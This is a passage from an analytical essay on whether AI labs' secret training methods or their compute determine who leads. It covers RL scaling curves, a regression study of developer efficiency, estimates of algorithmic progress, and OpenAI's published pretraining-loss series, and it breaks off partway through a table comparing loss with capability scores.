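The largest run took 100,000 chip-hours. A curve fitted to its first half closely predicted the second half, with a ceiling of 0.645 and a B of 1.70. With that B, a model has made 50% of its gain at Cmid and 98% at ten times Cmid. A leader with ten times its follower's compute is therefore far ahead if the follower is at Cmid. Once the follower has reached ten times Cmid, the leader has almost nothing left to gain from more of the same training.

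The curve helps to distinguish methods that raise the ceiling from methods that only reach it sooner.

| Change | Effect on the curve |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | Ceiling rises from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Newer formulas for turning scores into parameter changes | Higher ceiling |
| Room for 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| More problems in each training step | Slower start, higher ceiling |
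| Larger model | Higher ceiling, and better results with a sixth of the compute |
| Less idle time between generating attempts and training on them | Similar ceiling, reached sooner |

If the leader's secret only saves compute, a follower can make up for it by using more compute, but that doesn't help if the secret raises the ceiling. A follower with a ceiling of 0.52 would never reach 0.55 on these problems, however long it trained.

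But a follower may find another way to raise its ceiling. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into one recipe with a ceiling of 0.61, then undid them one at a time. Most of these versions had similar ceilings, within or close to the error margin of 0.02, and differed mainly in efficiency. The arithmetic fix, which added nine points in the earlier test, made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the other changes were in place. A developer that lacks one of several overlapping secrets may therefore lose very little.

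The estimated ceilings also depend on which curve researchers fit. A power law fitted to the first half of the largest run implied a ceiling of 1.0, or 0.74 when the team left out more of the early training. The actual pass rate levelled off near 0.65. The S-curve was right in this case, but its ceiling applies to one model and one set of problems, and a developer can change both.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, had mixed results. The researchers trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics and another on mathematics and code. They fitted two curves to the first 200 steps of each run, then compared them with the results up to step 350. One was the S-curve, and the other had no ceiling and rose by the same amount for every tenfold increase in compute. The two curves were often nearly indistinguishable over the first 200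 steps. After that, the mathematics run stayed closer to the curve without a ceiling, while the mixed run levelled off. Cheng and colleagues note that Meta reported steady gains like those of the mathematics run for Muse Spark, a model it introduced in April 2026. This is weak evidence that Muse Spark's gains have no ceiling, since the middle of an S-curve looks the same.

The choice of measure also matters here, as it did for the meek and mighty measures. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small networks at Google DeepMind to play two video games. They couldn't extrapolate the average score reliably, but Elo rose steadily, by 241 points for each tenfold increase in compute in one game and 224 in the other. While this trend holds, a network with ten times the compute of another gets the higher score about four times out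 of five. These networks learned from scratch, so the result may not carry over to language models.

Pretraining may limit what reinforcement learning can add to a language model. Cheng and colleagues often found that reinforcement learning made a model more likely to solve a problem at the first attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in 1,024 attempts. This suggests that the model learned to favour some of its existing strategies and neglect others. One exception was a task called BoxNet, where the original model rarely succeeded and training raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the original, but 16 attempts are too few to establish that the strategy was new.

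*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that models with more pretraining are better at puzzles just before reinforcement learning begins. If reinforcement learning builds mostly on abilities from pretraining, a developer that leads in pretraining compute will also be able to reach higher performance through reinforcement learning.

### Ord's argument about reinforcement learning and inference

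In October 2025 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued that reinforcement learning gives poor returns and that most of its benefit comes from letting models reason for longer. His main evidence was a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, showing how scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose with compute. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that slope, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A later chart for OpenAI's o3 fits this estimate, as the score rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning.

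Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 multiplied pretraining compute by about 100. Earlier estimates equated that with a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute, so Ord reckoned that a similar step would take a million times as much reinforcement learning compute. Developers could afford the first large increases because reinforcement learning began at around 1% of the cost of training. In July 2025, however, a chart from xAI suggested that it had used as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining. From there, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the whole training bill by 5.5. Ord concluded that cheap gains were nearly over and that most further gains would have to come from longer reasoning, which costs money at every use.

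This would help followers. By Ord's numbers, ten times as much reinforcement learning improves a model about as much as letting it reason for three times as long. A follower with a tenth of the leader's reinforcement learning could therefore match the leader's answers by tripling how long its model reasons, and the leader's advantage would be mainly a lower price per answer. But this works only for tasks that the follower's model can solve at all, and reinforcement learning has made some tasks possible that no amount of extra reasoning had.

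Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that longer reasoning is often better value but disputes how long it stays expensive. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December, but its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months. Epoch very roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability generally falls 5- to 10-fold a year. Benchmarks may overstate the fall, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on them.

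The reply also questions the slope. Ord estimated it from only a few points, on charts with no numbers on the compute axis, and OpenAI had little reason to economise while reinforcement learning was a small part of its costs. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the improved recipe gained more than twice as much per tenfold increase in compute as a standard one. If the slope in Ord's charts doubled, going from 20% to 80% would take 100 times as much reinforcement learning, instead of 10,000 times as much. The experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, though, and a steeper curve also reaches its ceiling sooner.

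### Progress in 2026

Progress in the first months of 2026 fits the reply better than it fits a general slowdown. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures of ability: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. On these three, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. There was no acceleration on the fourth measure, which is based on WeirdML, a coding test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and doesn't allow outside tools.

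Ord had expected at most a mild slowdown in 2026 and an appreciable one from 2027, so the results don't refute him. Developers also increased reinforcement learning and inference at about the same time, and Epoch AI could not separate the effects of the two. However, Ord's premise that progress from pretraining compute had stalled no longer holds, because OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall quickly again in early 2026. Baron and colleagues cite a forecast that in 2026 training sets would also match the whole stock of public human-written text. A shortage of text has evidently not stopped pretraining from improving, at least at OpenAI.

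The gains have been uneven across subjects. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score that a given amount of pretraining compute could support. On four of six benchmarks, estimates from older models held for newer ones, but in mathematical reasoning the best attainable score kept rising. Programs can check mathematical answers with little compute, which makes the subject well suited to reinforcement learning.

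### Limits that a secret method could move

*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) lists factors that can raise the performance ceiling in reinforcement learning, including the training data, the quality of the program that grades answers, the length of text the model can handle and the network's design. It says that arithmetic precision and the formula for learning from scores mainly affect efficiency. But Khatri's team found that both could raise the ceiling in a weaker recipe, so the same secret could be decisive or nearly worthless, depending on the rest of a developer's recipe.

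Secrets of this kind are also hard to keep. An employee could describe the arithmetic fix in a sentence, and MiniMax, a Chinese developer, had already published the problem and its solution. A large collection of training tasks with reliable graders is a better candidate for a lasting secret, because it takes a lot of work to build and nobody can pass it on in a conversation. A follower can build its own collection, but it has to repeat the work. Epoch AI suspects that better and more varied tasks account for much of the progress in reinforcement learning since o1 and o3.

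A secret method could also get more out of limited text. Kim and colleagues estimate that loss would approach about 1.9 with unlimited text and compute, far below the 3.17 that their best method approaches with 200 million tokens. Better methods may still gain a lot, although some of the difference must come from facts and phrases that the 200 million tokens don't contain. But outsiders found the known methods with small models and published them, so a leader is less likely to be able to keep such a discovery to itself for long.

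A secret inference method is more likely to make an answer cheaper than to stop rivals from producing it. A rival without the method can pay more per answer until it runs short of chips or money. If costs keep falling 5- to 10-fold a year for everyone, a method that cuts the cost of an answer to a third gives the leader a head start of six to eight months.

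## Statistical comparisons of developers

Finished models offer indirect evidence of how much unpublished methods help, which experiments on published methods can't show. If two companies train models with equal compute in the same year and one model scores higher, its developer probably had better methods or data, even if outsiders don't know what they were. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) makes this comparison across 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

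### How the study separates compute from methods

Mertens and colleagues measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. After correcting the scores for lucky guesses, they fitted one equation to all the models:

ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 · log10(C) + period effect + company effect + residual

Here y is the score as a fraction and C is training compute. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which has no upper limit. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to it, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%. The period effect is the same for all models from the same stretch of months and represents progress that all developers share. The company effect is the same for all of one developer's models. It is the "secret sauce" of the title and could come from private data, training recipes, teacher models or good engineering. The residual is the part of each model's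 result that the other terms don't explain.

Dividing an effect by 0.79 converts it into orders of magnitude of compute. Meta's effect of 0.535 converts to 0.68, so small developers would have needed 4.8 times (10^0.68) Meta's compute to get the same scores.

| Developer | Compute factor relative to small developers | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 | Yes |
| Microsoft | 60 | Yes |
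| 01.AI | 23 | Yes |
| xAI | 13 | No |
| OpenAI | 10 | No |
| Anthropic | 9 | No |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 7 | Yes |
| Google | 6 | Yes |
| Meta | 5 | Borderline |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | No |

The study's main figure, that some developers are up to 61 times as compute-efficient as others, therefore compares Nvidia with a group of small developers. It is little evidence about the companies whose lead is in dispute. OpenAI's estimated efficiency factor is 1.2 times Anthropic's, but given the standard error of OpenAI's estimate, OpenAI's factor could be anywhere from 0.2 to about 550.

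The study also estimates how much each factor contributes to differences in scores. The same few companies train most of the large models, so compute and company overlap, and the overlap is attributed to whichever enters the equation first. A Shapley decomposition, a method from game theory, averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. Suppose compute alone explained 40% of the differences, company alone 30%, and the two together 50%. Compute would add 40 points if it entered first and 20 if it entered second, so its share would be 30 points, leaving 20 for company.

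In the real data, compute explains 32% of the differences among all 809 models and 45% among those of the ten major developers. Company effects explain 14–18%, rising to as much as 34% when the major developers' models are split by size. Shared progress explains 3–10%. In the full sample, the remaining 47% is specific to individual models. Even within one company, after allowing for date and compute, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

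### Cheap models and frontier models

Compute matters much more at the frontier. The best model in the first period of the data was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best in the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute, which they summarise as 80–90%. The log-odds were 2.5 higher for GPT-4.5 than for Llama 2 70B. Extra compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and company effects 0.3. The models' residuals subtracted 1.3, since GPT-4.5 did worse than expected from its compute.

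Methods matter more for small models. The smallest model from a major developer that could score 15% needed 50 times less compute at the end of the period than at the start. Private methods and shared progress contributed about equally to that reduction.

The two findings are compatible. The study estimates that compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold, so a private method equivalent to 5 or 10 times as much compute is a small part of the total. But when two developers use the same small amount of compute, their methods determine which has the better model. Mertens and colleagues conclude that private methods mainly improve models trained with little compute, and that a company is unlikely to stay ahead without better access to compute.

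That conclusion is about growth over time, but a lead depends on the difference between two developers at a given time. If leader and follower both raise their compute 5,000-fold, compute can explain nearly all of each one's progress without explaining any of the gap between them. A follower with a third of the leader's compute would be ahead if its private algorithms made that compute five times as effective.

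The study's regression table also casts doubt on the idea that private methods matter mainly for smaller models. Ten times the compute adds 1.10 to the log-odds among the major developers' smaller models, but only 0.47 among their larger ones. When extra compute raises scores less, matching a given advantage in score takes more of it. By the study's conversion, OpenAI's large models are about 31 times as compute-efficient as Meta's, though this figure is very rough because it is based on only 61 models. But if returns to compute do flatten at the top of this exam, it becomes harder for a developer to make up for lacking a secret method by using more compute.

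### Whether the compute figures can be trusted

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training compute. For 16 models, Mertens and colleagues used estimates from LifeArchitect.ai, a website run by Alan D. Thompson. He estimates the number of parameters and multiplies it by a ratio of tokens to parameters to get the number of training tokens. Since compute is about six operations per parameter per token, a twofold error in the parameters becomes a fourfold error in compute.

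The study's figure for GPT-4.5, 10^27.6 (4 × 10^27) FLOP, is almost certainly too high. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at the usual precision, so even 100,000 of them running at full speed for 165 days would have performed only 1.4 × 10^27 operations. Real training runs reach perhaps 40% of full speed.

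The table below shows the part of the 2.5 rise in log-odds that compute would explain under different figures. It keeps the slope at 0.79, although refitting the equation would change the slope somewhat.

| Basis for GPT-4.5's compute | FLOP | Share of the rise that compute explains |
|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | 4 × 10^27 | More than all of it |
| Largest cluster, longest run, 40% of full speed | 6 × 10^26 | About 90% |
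| Smallest cluster, shortest run, 40% of full speed | 1.2 × 10^26 | About 70% |
| Epoch AI's list of large models | 6.4 × 10^25 | About 60% |

Compute remains the largest single factor in every row. However, Llama 2 70B is an odd starting point because it was not the frontier model in 2023. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that March, using about 26 times as much compute to train it.

Mertens and colleagues anticipated doubts about the closed models and repeated the analysis without LifeArchitect's figures. DeepSeek-V3 was then the best late model, and they still found that compute was the main driver. But they put DeepSeek-V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, which comes from applying the formula to all 671 billion of its parameters. As a mixture-of-experts model, it uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so the right figure is about 3.3 × 10^24, roughly 18 times lower. The 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek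 reported are also too few for the higher figure. With the lower figure and the same slope, compute explains only about a quarter of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V3. The check therefore does not support the main result, and the same mistake probably helps explain why DeepSeek comes last in the table of company factors.

Better outside estimates of compute would not entirely solve the problem. For some closed models, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. When it tried this on DeepSeek-V2, whose compute is public, the estimate was 4.6 times too high. The method overestimates the compute of unusually efficient developers, so a regression on its estimates would hide the advantage the regression is meant to find.

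### What a company effect leaves out

Some of the "secret sauce" is compute used to train other models. The model that passed the 15% mark with the least compute was Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Nvidia made it by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and training what remained to imitate the original. The study counts only that last stage, although training the original took about 300 times as much compute. Microsoft, which has the second-highest factor, trained its small Phi models largely on text generated by bigger models. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gives an older example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's ability with 3% of its training compute. A developer can save compute this way only if it has a stronger model of its own or access to someone else's.

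Developers with bigger budgets also tend to have better methods. The company effect absorbs only the constant part of a developer's advantage, and a developer's private methods improve as its budget grows. If each tenfold increase in compute came with private improvements worth another factor of 2, the regression would attribute the whole gain to compute, and almost a quarter of the measured effect of scale would actually come from methods.

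Algorithms that gain from scale cause a similar problem. A constant company effect assigns the same factor to a developer's smallest and largest models, so any extra gain from the algorithm at large scale is counted as a return to compute. Mertens and colleagues checked whether the slope had changed over time. It rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, which is consistent with the use of such algorithms, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out no change. They had too few models to estimate a separate slope for each company.

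Mertens and colleagues also excluded ten reasoning models, and adding them lowers the estimated contribution of scale to progress at the frontier. This omission matters more each year, since OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 and still got a better model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to new post-training methods. For two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute. The 80–90% figure is therefore a poor guide to the frontier after early 2025, though the change doesn't by itself show that secret methods decide who leads.

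### How fast the compute for a given ability falls

A developer benefits less from its own methods if everyone else's improve quickly. Mertens and colleagues find that shared progress multiplied effective compute by 7.5 between the first and last periods. Nearly all of that progress came before the spring of 2024, and their estimates show none after that.

Other researchers have estimated the annual rate with different data. For each estimate, the last column of the table gives the time a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would take to reach the leader's present level, if it bought no more chips and got every improvement immediately.

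| Estimate | Yearly fall in training compute for a given ability | Range | Follower's wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 2.1 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 2 to 50 | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess for all stages of training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 1 year |
| Aaron Scher's best guess | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 9 months |

Scher measured catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the least compute used so far to reach a given level of ability falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk, reports a median rate across levels of 16-fold a year, or 60-fold when he weighted the levels by how much he trusted them. Distilled models raise such estimates. That is reasonable for a follower that can distil from the leader, but it exaggerates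 how fast the leader improves.

Differences between companies can also be mistaken for progress over time. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute, probably because OpenAI had better methods than xAI. Treating that difference as a trend would imply a fivefold gain every month, or 244 millionfold a year. Ho acknowledges a milder version of this mistake in one of his models, which assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower as a result.

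Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combined one estimate of efficiency growth in running models with three in training them and got 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. He then simulated whether AI research could keep accelerating without extra chips or people. It did in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. The rate of efficiency growth accounted for more of the uncertainty than everything else combined. This uncertain rate therefore affects both how quickly a follower catches up and whether a leader's research can keep accelerating on its own.

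### What counts as algorithmic progress

Steven Byrnes, an AI-safety researcher, thinks that many of these numbers measure different things. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he starts with three well-known claims that seem to agree. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, Dario Amodei guesses that the gain is fourfold a year, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the compute needed to run a model of a given quality falls threefold a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Byrnes accepts only the last as a fair description, and believes that distillation explains most of that fall.

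He puts progress since 2018 into five groups. Improvements to the learning algorithm, beyond the Transformer, add up to less than a 10-fold gain, or about 30% a year. Methods that let models handle long texts are important, but he can't quantify them. Optimisations for particular chips might give a 20-fold gain over a careless first version, but the possible gain is limited. Better data includes distillation and text that companies pay experts to write. The last group, which includes reasoning and tool use, lets models do new things and can't be measured on a scale of efficiency.

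Amodei's figure would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years, which Byrnes cannot reconcile with that list. He suspects double counting. For example, a company might use its chips at 60% of capacity, then drop to 40% after buying many more because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. If its engineers then get back to 60%, the company may record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but outsiders who assume 60% throughout have already counted that gain as extra compute.

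Byrnes admits that he has never trained a language model and wrote the essay quickly. After readers objected, he raised his estimate for learning algorithms from 3–5x to 10x. One reply to the first version, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, put the gain from optimisations at about 2x. It also pointed out that Gopher, which DeepMind trained in 2021, was better relative to its compute than two open models from 2023, whose developers had made no obvious mistakes. If so, DeepMind was more than a year ahead of what outsiders could do with public knowledge.

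His categories are useful for thinking about leads because rivals can copy advances in some far more easily than in others. A rival can pick up a new learning algorithm from a paper or a conversation. Optimisations for one company's cluster may be useless on another's, but a rival's engineers can usually do the same work for their own. Each developer has to buy or build its own expert data and its own training tasks for reinforcement learning. If Byrnes is right that learning algorithms have improved by only about 30% a year, a year of secret progress on them would give a developer much less than the lead Aschenbrenner forecasts, which is equivalent to having 10 or 100 times as much compute. Most of such a lead would have to come from data and post-training.

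### Rich developers that fell behind

Compute alone did not put Meta, xAI and Google at the front. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), an essay on the state of AI in the second quarter of 2026, counts only five companies that could spend billions on a leading model and judges that these three were getting poor value for their money. Google had almost as many AI chips as Microsoft and Amazon combined, yet fewer than 1% of respondents to an informal survey preferred its Gemini for coding. xAI had built two giant data centres in record time but was handing one of them, Colossus 1, to Anthropic because it couldn't make use of it.

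The pattern is similar for single models. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 3 with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic used perhaps 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it released in the same month, February 2025. xAI used more than four times as much compute as Anthropic even at the top of Epoch AI's range for Claude, but it gained no lasting lead.

Two of the three have since narrowed the gap considerably. On the Intelligence Index, which the AI testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 18 in April 2025. A year later Muse Spark scored 52, behind only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*, Meta had spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining, with changes to the network design, the optimizer and the choice of data. Hindustan Times' *Meta believes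 Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier* reported that Muse Wonder Full reached 56 in October 2026, two points behind Claude Opus 5.5. xAI, now part of SpaceX, recovered even faster. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) reported that Grok 4.6 scored 61 in August, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and two points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.

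Neither company has stayed there. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced much of its index on 27 October, and 60% of the new version uses questions or answers that developers can't see. Anthropic and OpenAI took the top five places, led by Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came sixth at 50. Meta and xAI had no model in the top six. The scores can't be compared with the earlier ones because the tests changed, and part of the drop may be because the older, more public tests overstated some models' abilities.

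These cases are good evidence that compute alone doesn't make a developer the leader. They also suggest that a company with enough chips and money can catch up from far behind in methods within about a year. Meta's recovery is the clearer example, because Meta already had the compute and changed how it used it. A developer without a large cluster could have hired the same researchers and still been unable to train the model.

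## What laboratories' internal figures show

Outsiders have to guess how much compute went into a finished model, but the laboratories know. In late 2026, two of them disclosed some of their records. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models going back to GPT-3.5. Anthropic gave METR eleven weeks of access to its research data and later released its own loss curve. OpenAI's figures are the best available check on the claim that pretraining had saturated, and METR's study gives some idea of how much of a leading laboratory's progress comes from methods that outsiders can't see.

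### OpenAI's loss since 2022

OpenAI measures the loss of each base model (the model as it stands after pretraining) on code from its own codebase that it held out of training. Code is more predictable than ordinary text, so these losses are much lower than the ones quoted so far, and the floor of 1.7 from *Meek Models* doesn't apply to them. The table combines figures from Jakub Pachocki's essay for OpenAI with others that Kaplan quoted in his reply, which appear in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. The value for GPT-5.6 Sol is approximate and comes from a comparison by Microsoft.

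| Model | Year | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | about 0.82 | 2.27 |
| Model that OpenAI used on open mathematics problems | 2026 | 0.76 | 2.14 |

The loss stayed close to GPT-4's through GPT-5.2 in December 2025, except for GPT-4.5, an unusually large model. It began to fall with GPT-5.3 and was below 0.8 by November 2026.

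### How a plateau passed for saturation

Many people had concluded during the flat years that pretraining was finished. The Information reported in November 2024 that OpenAI's next large model, codenamed Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left that year, told Reuters the same month that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In December he predicted that pretraining as people knew it would end, because there is only one internet to train on. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued more broadly in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the relationship between training compute and performance had become uncertain and was changing quickly.

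The reports about Orion were right about the model. OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and its loss was 0.034 below GPT-4's, less than half the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. That is a poor return on the compute. If the floor for this code is 0.65 and the exponent is 0.155, that drop takes only about 2.5 times GPT-4's effective compute. By the estimates in the previous section, GPT-4.5 used between three and thirty times GPT-4's physical compute, not counting two years of better algorithms.

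One disappointing model can't establish that returns have saturated, and neither can a flat line on a chart plotted against date. Saturation in compute can be observed only if compute rises, and most leading models of those years used less than three times as much as GPT-4. Developers also used some of their gains to make models cheaper to run. A small model needs more training compute than a compute-optimal one to reach the same loss, so a company that matches last year's loss with a smaller model has made progress that the chart leaves out. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's series as confirmation that pretraining never stalled, but would still like to see the same plot against training FLOP, which would be much stronger evidence.

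Failed training runs can also make returns to scale appear to flatten. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong commenter gw calls it common knowledge that OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In December 2025 The Information described a new OpenAI pretraining method that had run into problems, and a successor meant to fix them. If this account is right, OpenAI had the chips but lacked a training method that worked at that scale, which from outside looks the same as having reached the limit of what more chips can achieve.

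Hooker's claim holds up best of the three. Loss began falling again, but the series doesn't separate the effects of compute and methods, so the decline is consistent with her view that the relationship between compute and performance keeps changing. Sutskever's forecast about the supply of text may still come true. His statement that results had plateaued was fair for 2024 but not for 2026.

### The steep fall in 2026

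In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines, joined at a breakpoint, to the losses of OpenAI's models by release date. They left out one unreleased internal model. Before February 2026, loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

The multiple of seven depends a good deal on what the earlier line averages. At 0.022 a year, loss would fall by about 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026, slightly less than it fell from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. The earlier slope therefore averages one large drop with almost three years of very little change, and OpenAI never progressed steadily at that rate.

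Even so, an acceleration of any size is the opposite of what the scaling law predicts, which is that loss will fall by less each year if effective compute grows steadily. Loss can fall faster only if effective compute grows faster, the exponent improves, or a developer releases several years of progress at once.

How much faster depends on the floor. The next table illustrates this by applying the Chinchilla exponent of 0.155 to a fall from 0.90 to 0.76. OpenAI hasn't published an exponent for its own code. The last column assumes that effective compute grows 14-fold a year, the historical rate given in *Meek Models*.

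| Assumed floor | Growth in effective compute needed | Time at the historical rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3-fold | 5 months |
| 0.30 | 6-fold | 8 months |
| 0.50 | 16-fold | 13 months |
| 0.60 | 58-fold | 18 months |
| 0.65 | 200-fold | 2 years |

OpenAI covered this distance in less than a year. If the floor is 0.50 or lower, that was roughly the ordinary pace, and the flat years need explaining. If the floor is 0.65, the company made two years of progress in under one. Pachocki expects models to enter a window of 0.68 to 0.70, so he presumably thinks the floor is below that window.

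Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw similarly thinks OpenAI fixed its pretraining, applied the ideas it had accumulated, and then used chips that were already available but had lacked a working training recipe. gw calls this the null hypothesis and criticises METR for not including it.

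Two years of stored progress fits the last row of the table well, and I find no strong reason in the series to prefer a more dramatic explanation.

The cause affects how long a lead lasts. A backlog can be cleared only once, and rivals whose pretraining never broke down may have made the same gains gradually. If AI systems are doing the research, the gains could continue, and they would go first to whoever has the best internal models. Pachocki thinks this could produce an avalanche of pretraining advances as soon as 2027, partly because researchers have often missed simple insights for years. Simple insights are also the easiest for rivals to copy or to find with their own AI.

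### Whether the measurement is sound

Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. A small test set makes the level of the loss uncertain, but it affects the trend less, because every model predicts the same passages and an unusually easy set would lower the loss for all of them.

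A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, could have hidden some improvement during the flat years. OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it's unclear whether the published figures correct for this. If the new tokenizer fits 5% more text into each token, a model of unchanged ability would have a loss per token about 5% higher, or 0.96 instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be a real improvement of about 0.05. This wouldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

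The choice of test is a more serious problem for the recent figures. A developer can lower its loss on code by training on more code, and Raschka expects some pretraining gains to come from such changes to the training mix. Part of the fall since February could therefore come from a shift towards programming, with less improvement on other text.

### Microsoft's score on the same test

Microsoft is the only other developer to have reported a result on OpenAI's test. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, announced that MAI-2 Base had a loss of 0.819, in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft used the same held-out code and tokenizer as OpenAI, so the two losses are directly comparable, which is almost never true of figures from different laboratories.

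The result makes it less likely that OpenAI's losses fell only because its newer models had trained on text resembling its private codebase. If that were the whole explanation, a model from another company should have done much worse. The result also puts Microsoft fairly close behind OpenAI. At the pace METR measured for 2026, the gap between 0.819 and 0.76 equals four to five months of OpenAI's progress.

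Microsoft, though, is a major shareholder in OpenAI and has had rights to its technology for years, and Suleyman himself describes Microsoft's access to the test set as exceptional. Microsoft may therefore have learned through a contract what other followers would have to discover or reconstruct. His announcement also omitted the training compute, so Microsoft could have matched OpenAI's methods or made up for worse ones with more chips. The comparison shows that a second company can reach this loss, but it is weak evidence that one independent of OpenAI can.

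For wider comparisons, Suleyman suggests measuring bits per byte, which removes the effect of the tokenizer by dividing the loss by the text's length in bytes rather than in tokens. Laboratories would still need a test set that none of them had trained on.

### Kaplan's objections

Pachocki published the series to support a proposal that laboratories agree on limits to pretraining loss and not pass each one until they can monitor their models well enough. In his reply for Anthropic, Kaplan objected that loss doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning, that developers can change the figure by adjusting the training mix or the test format, and that a cap would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous.

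The first two also apply to anyone who uses loss to measure a lead. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

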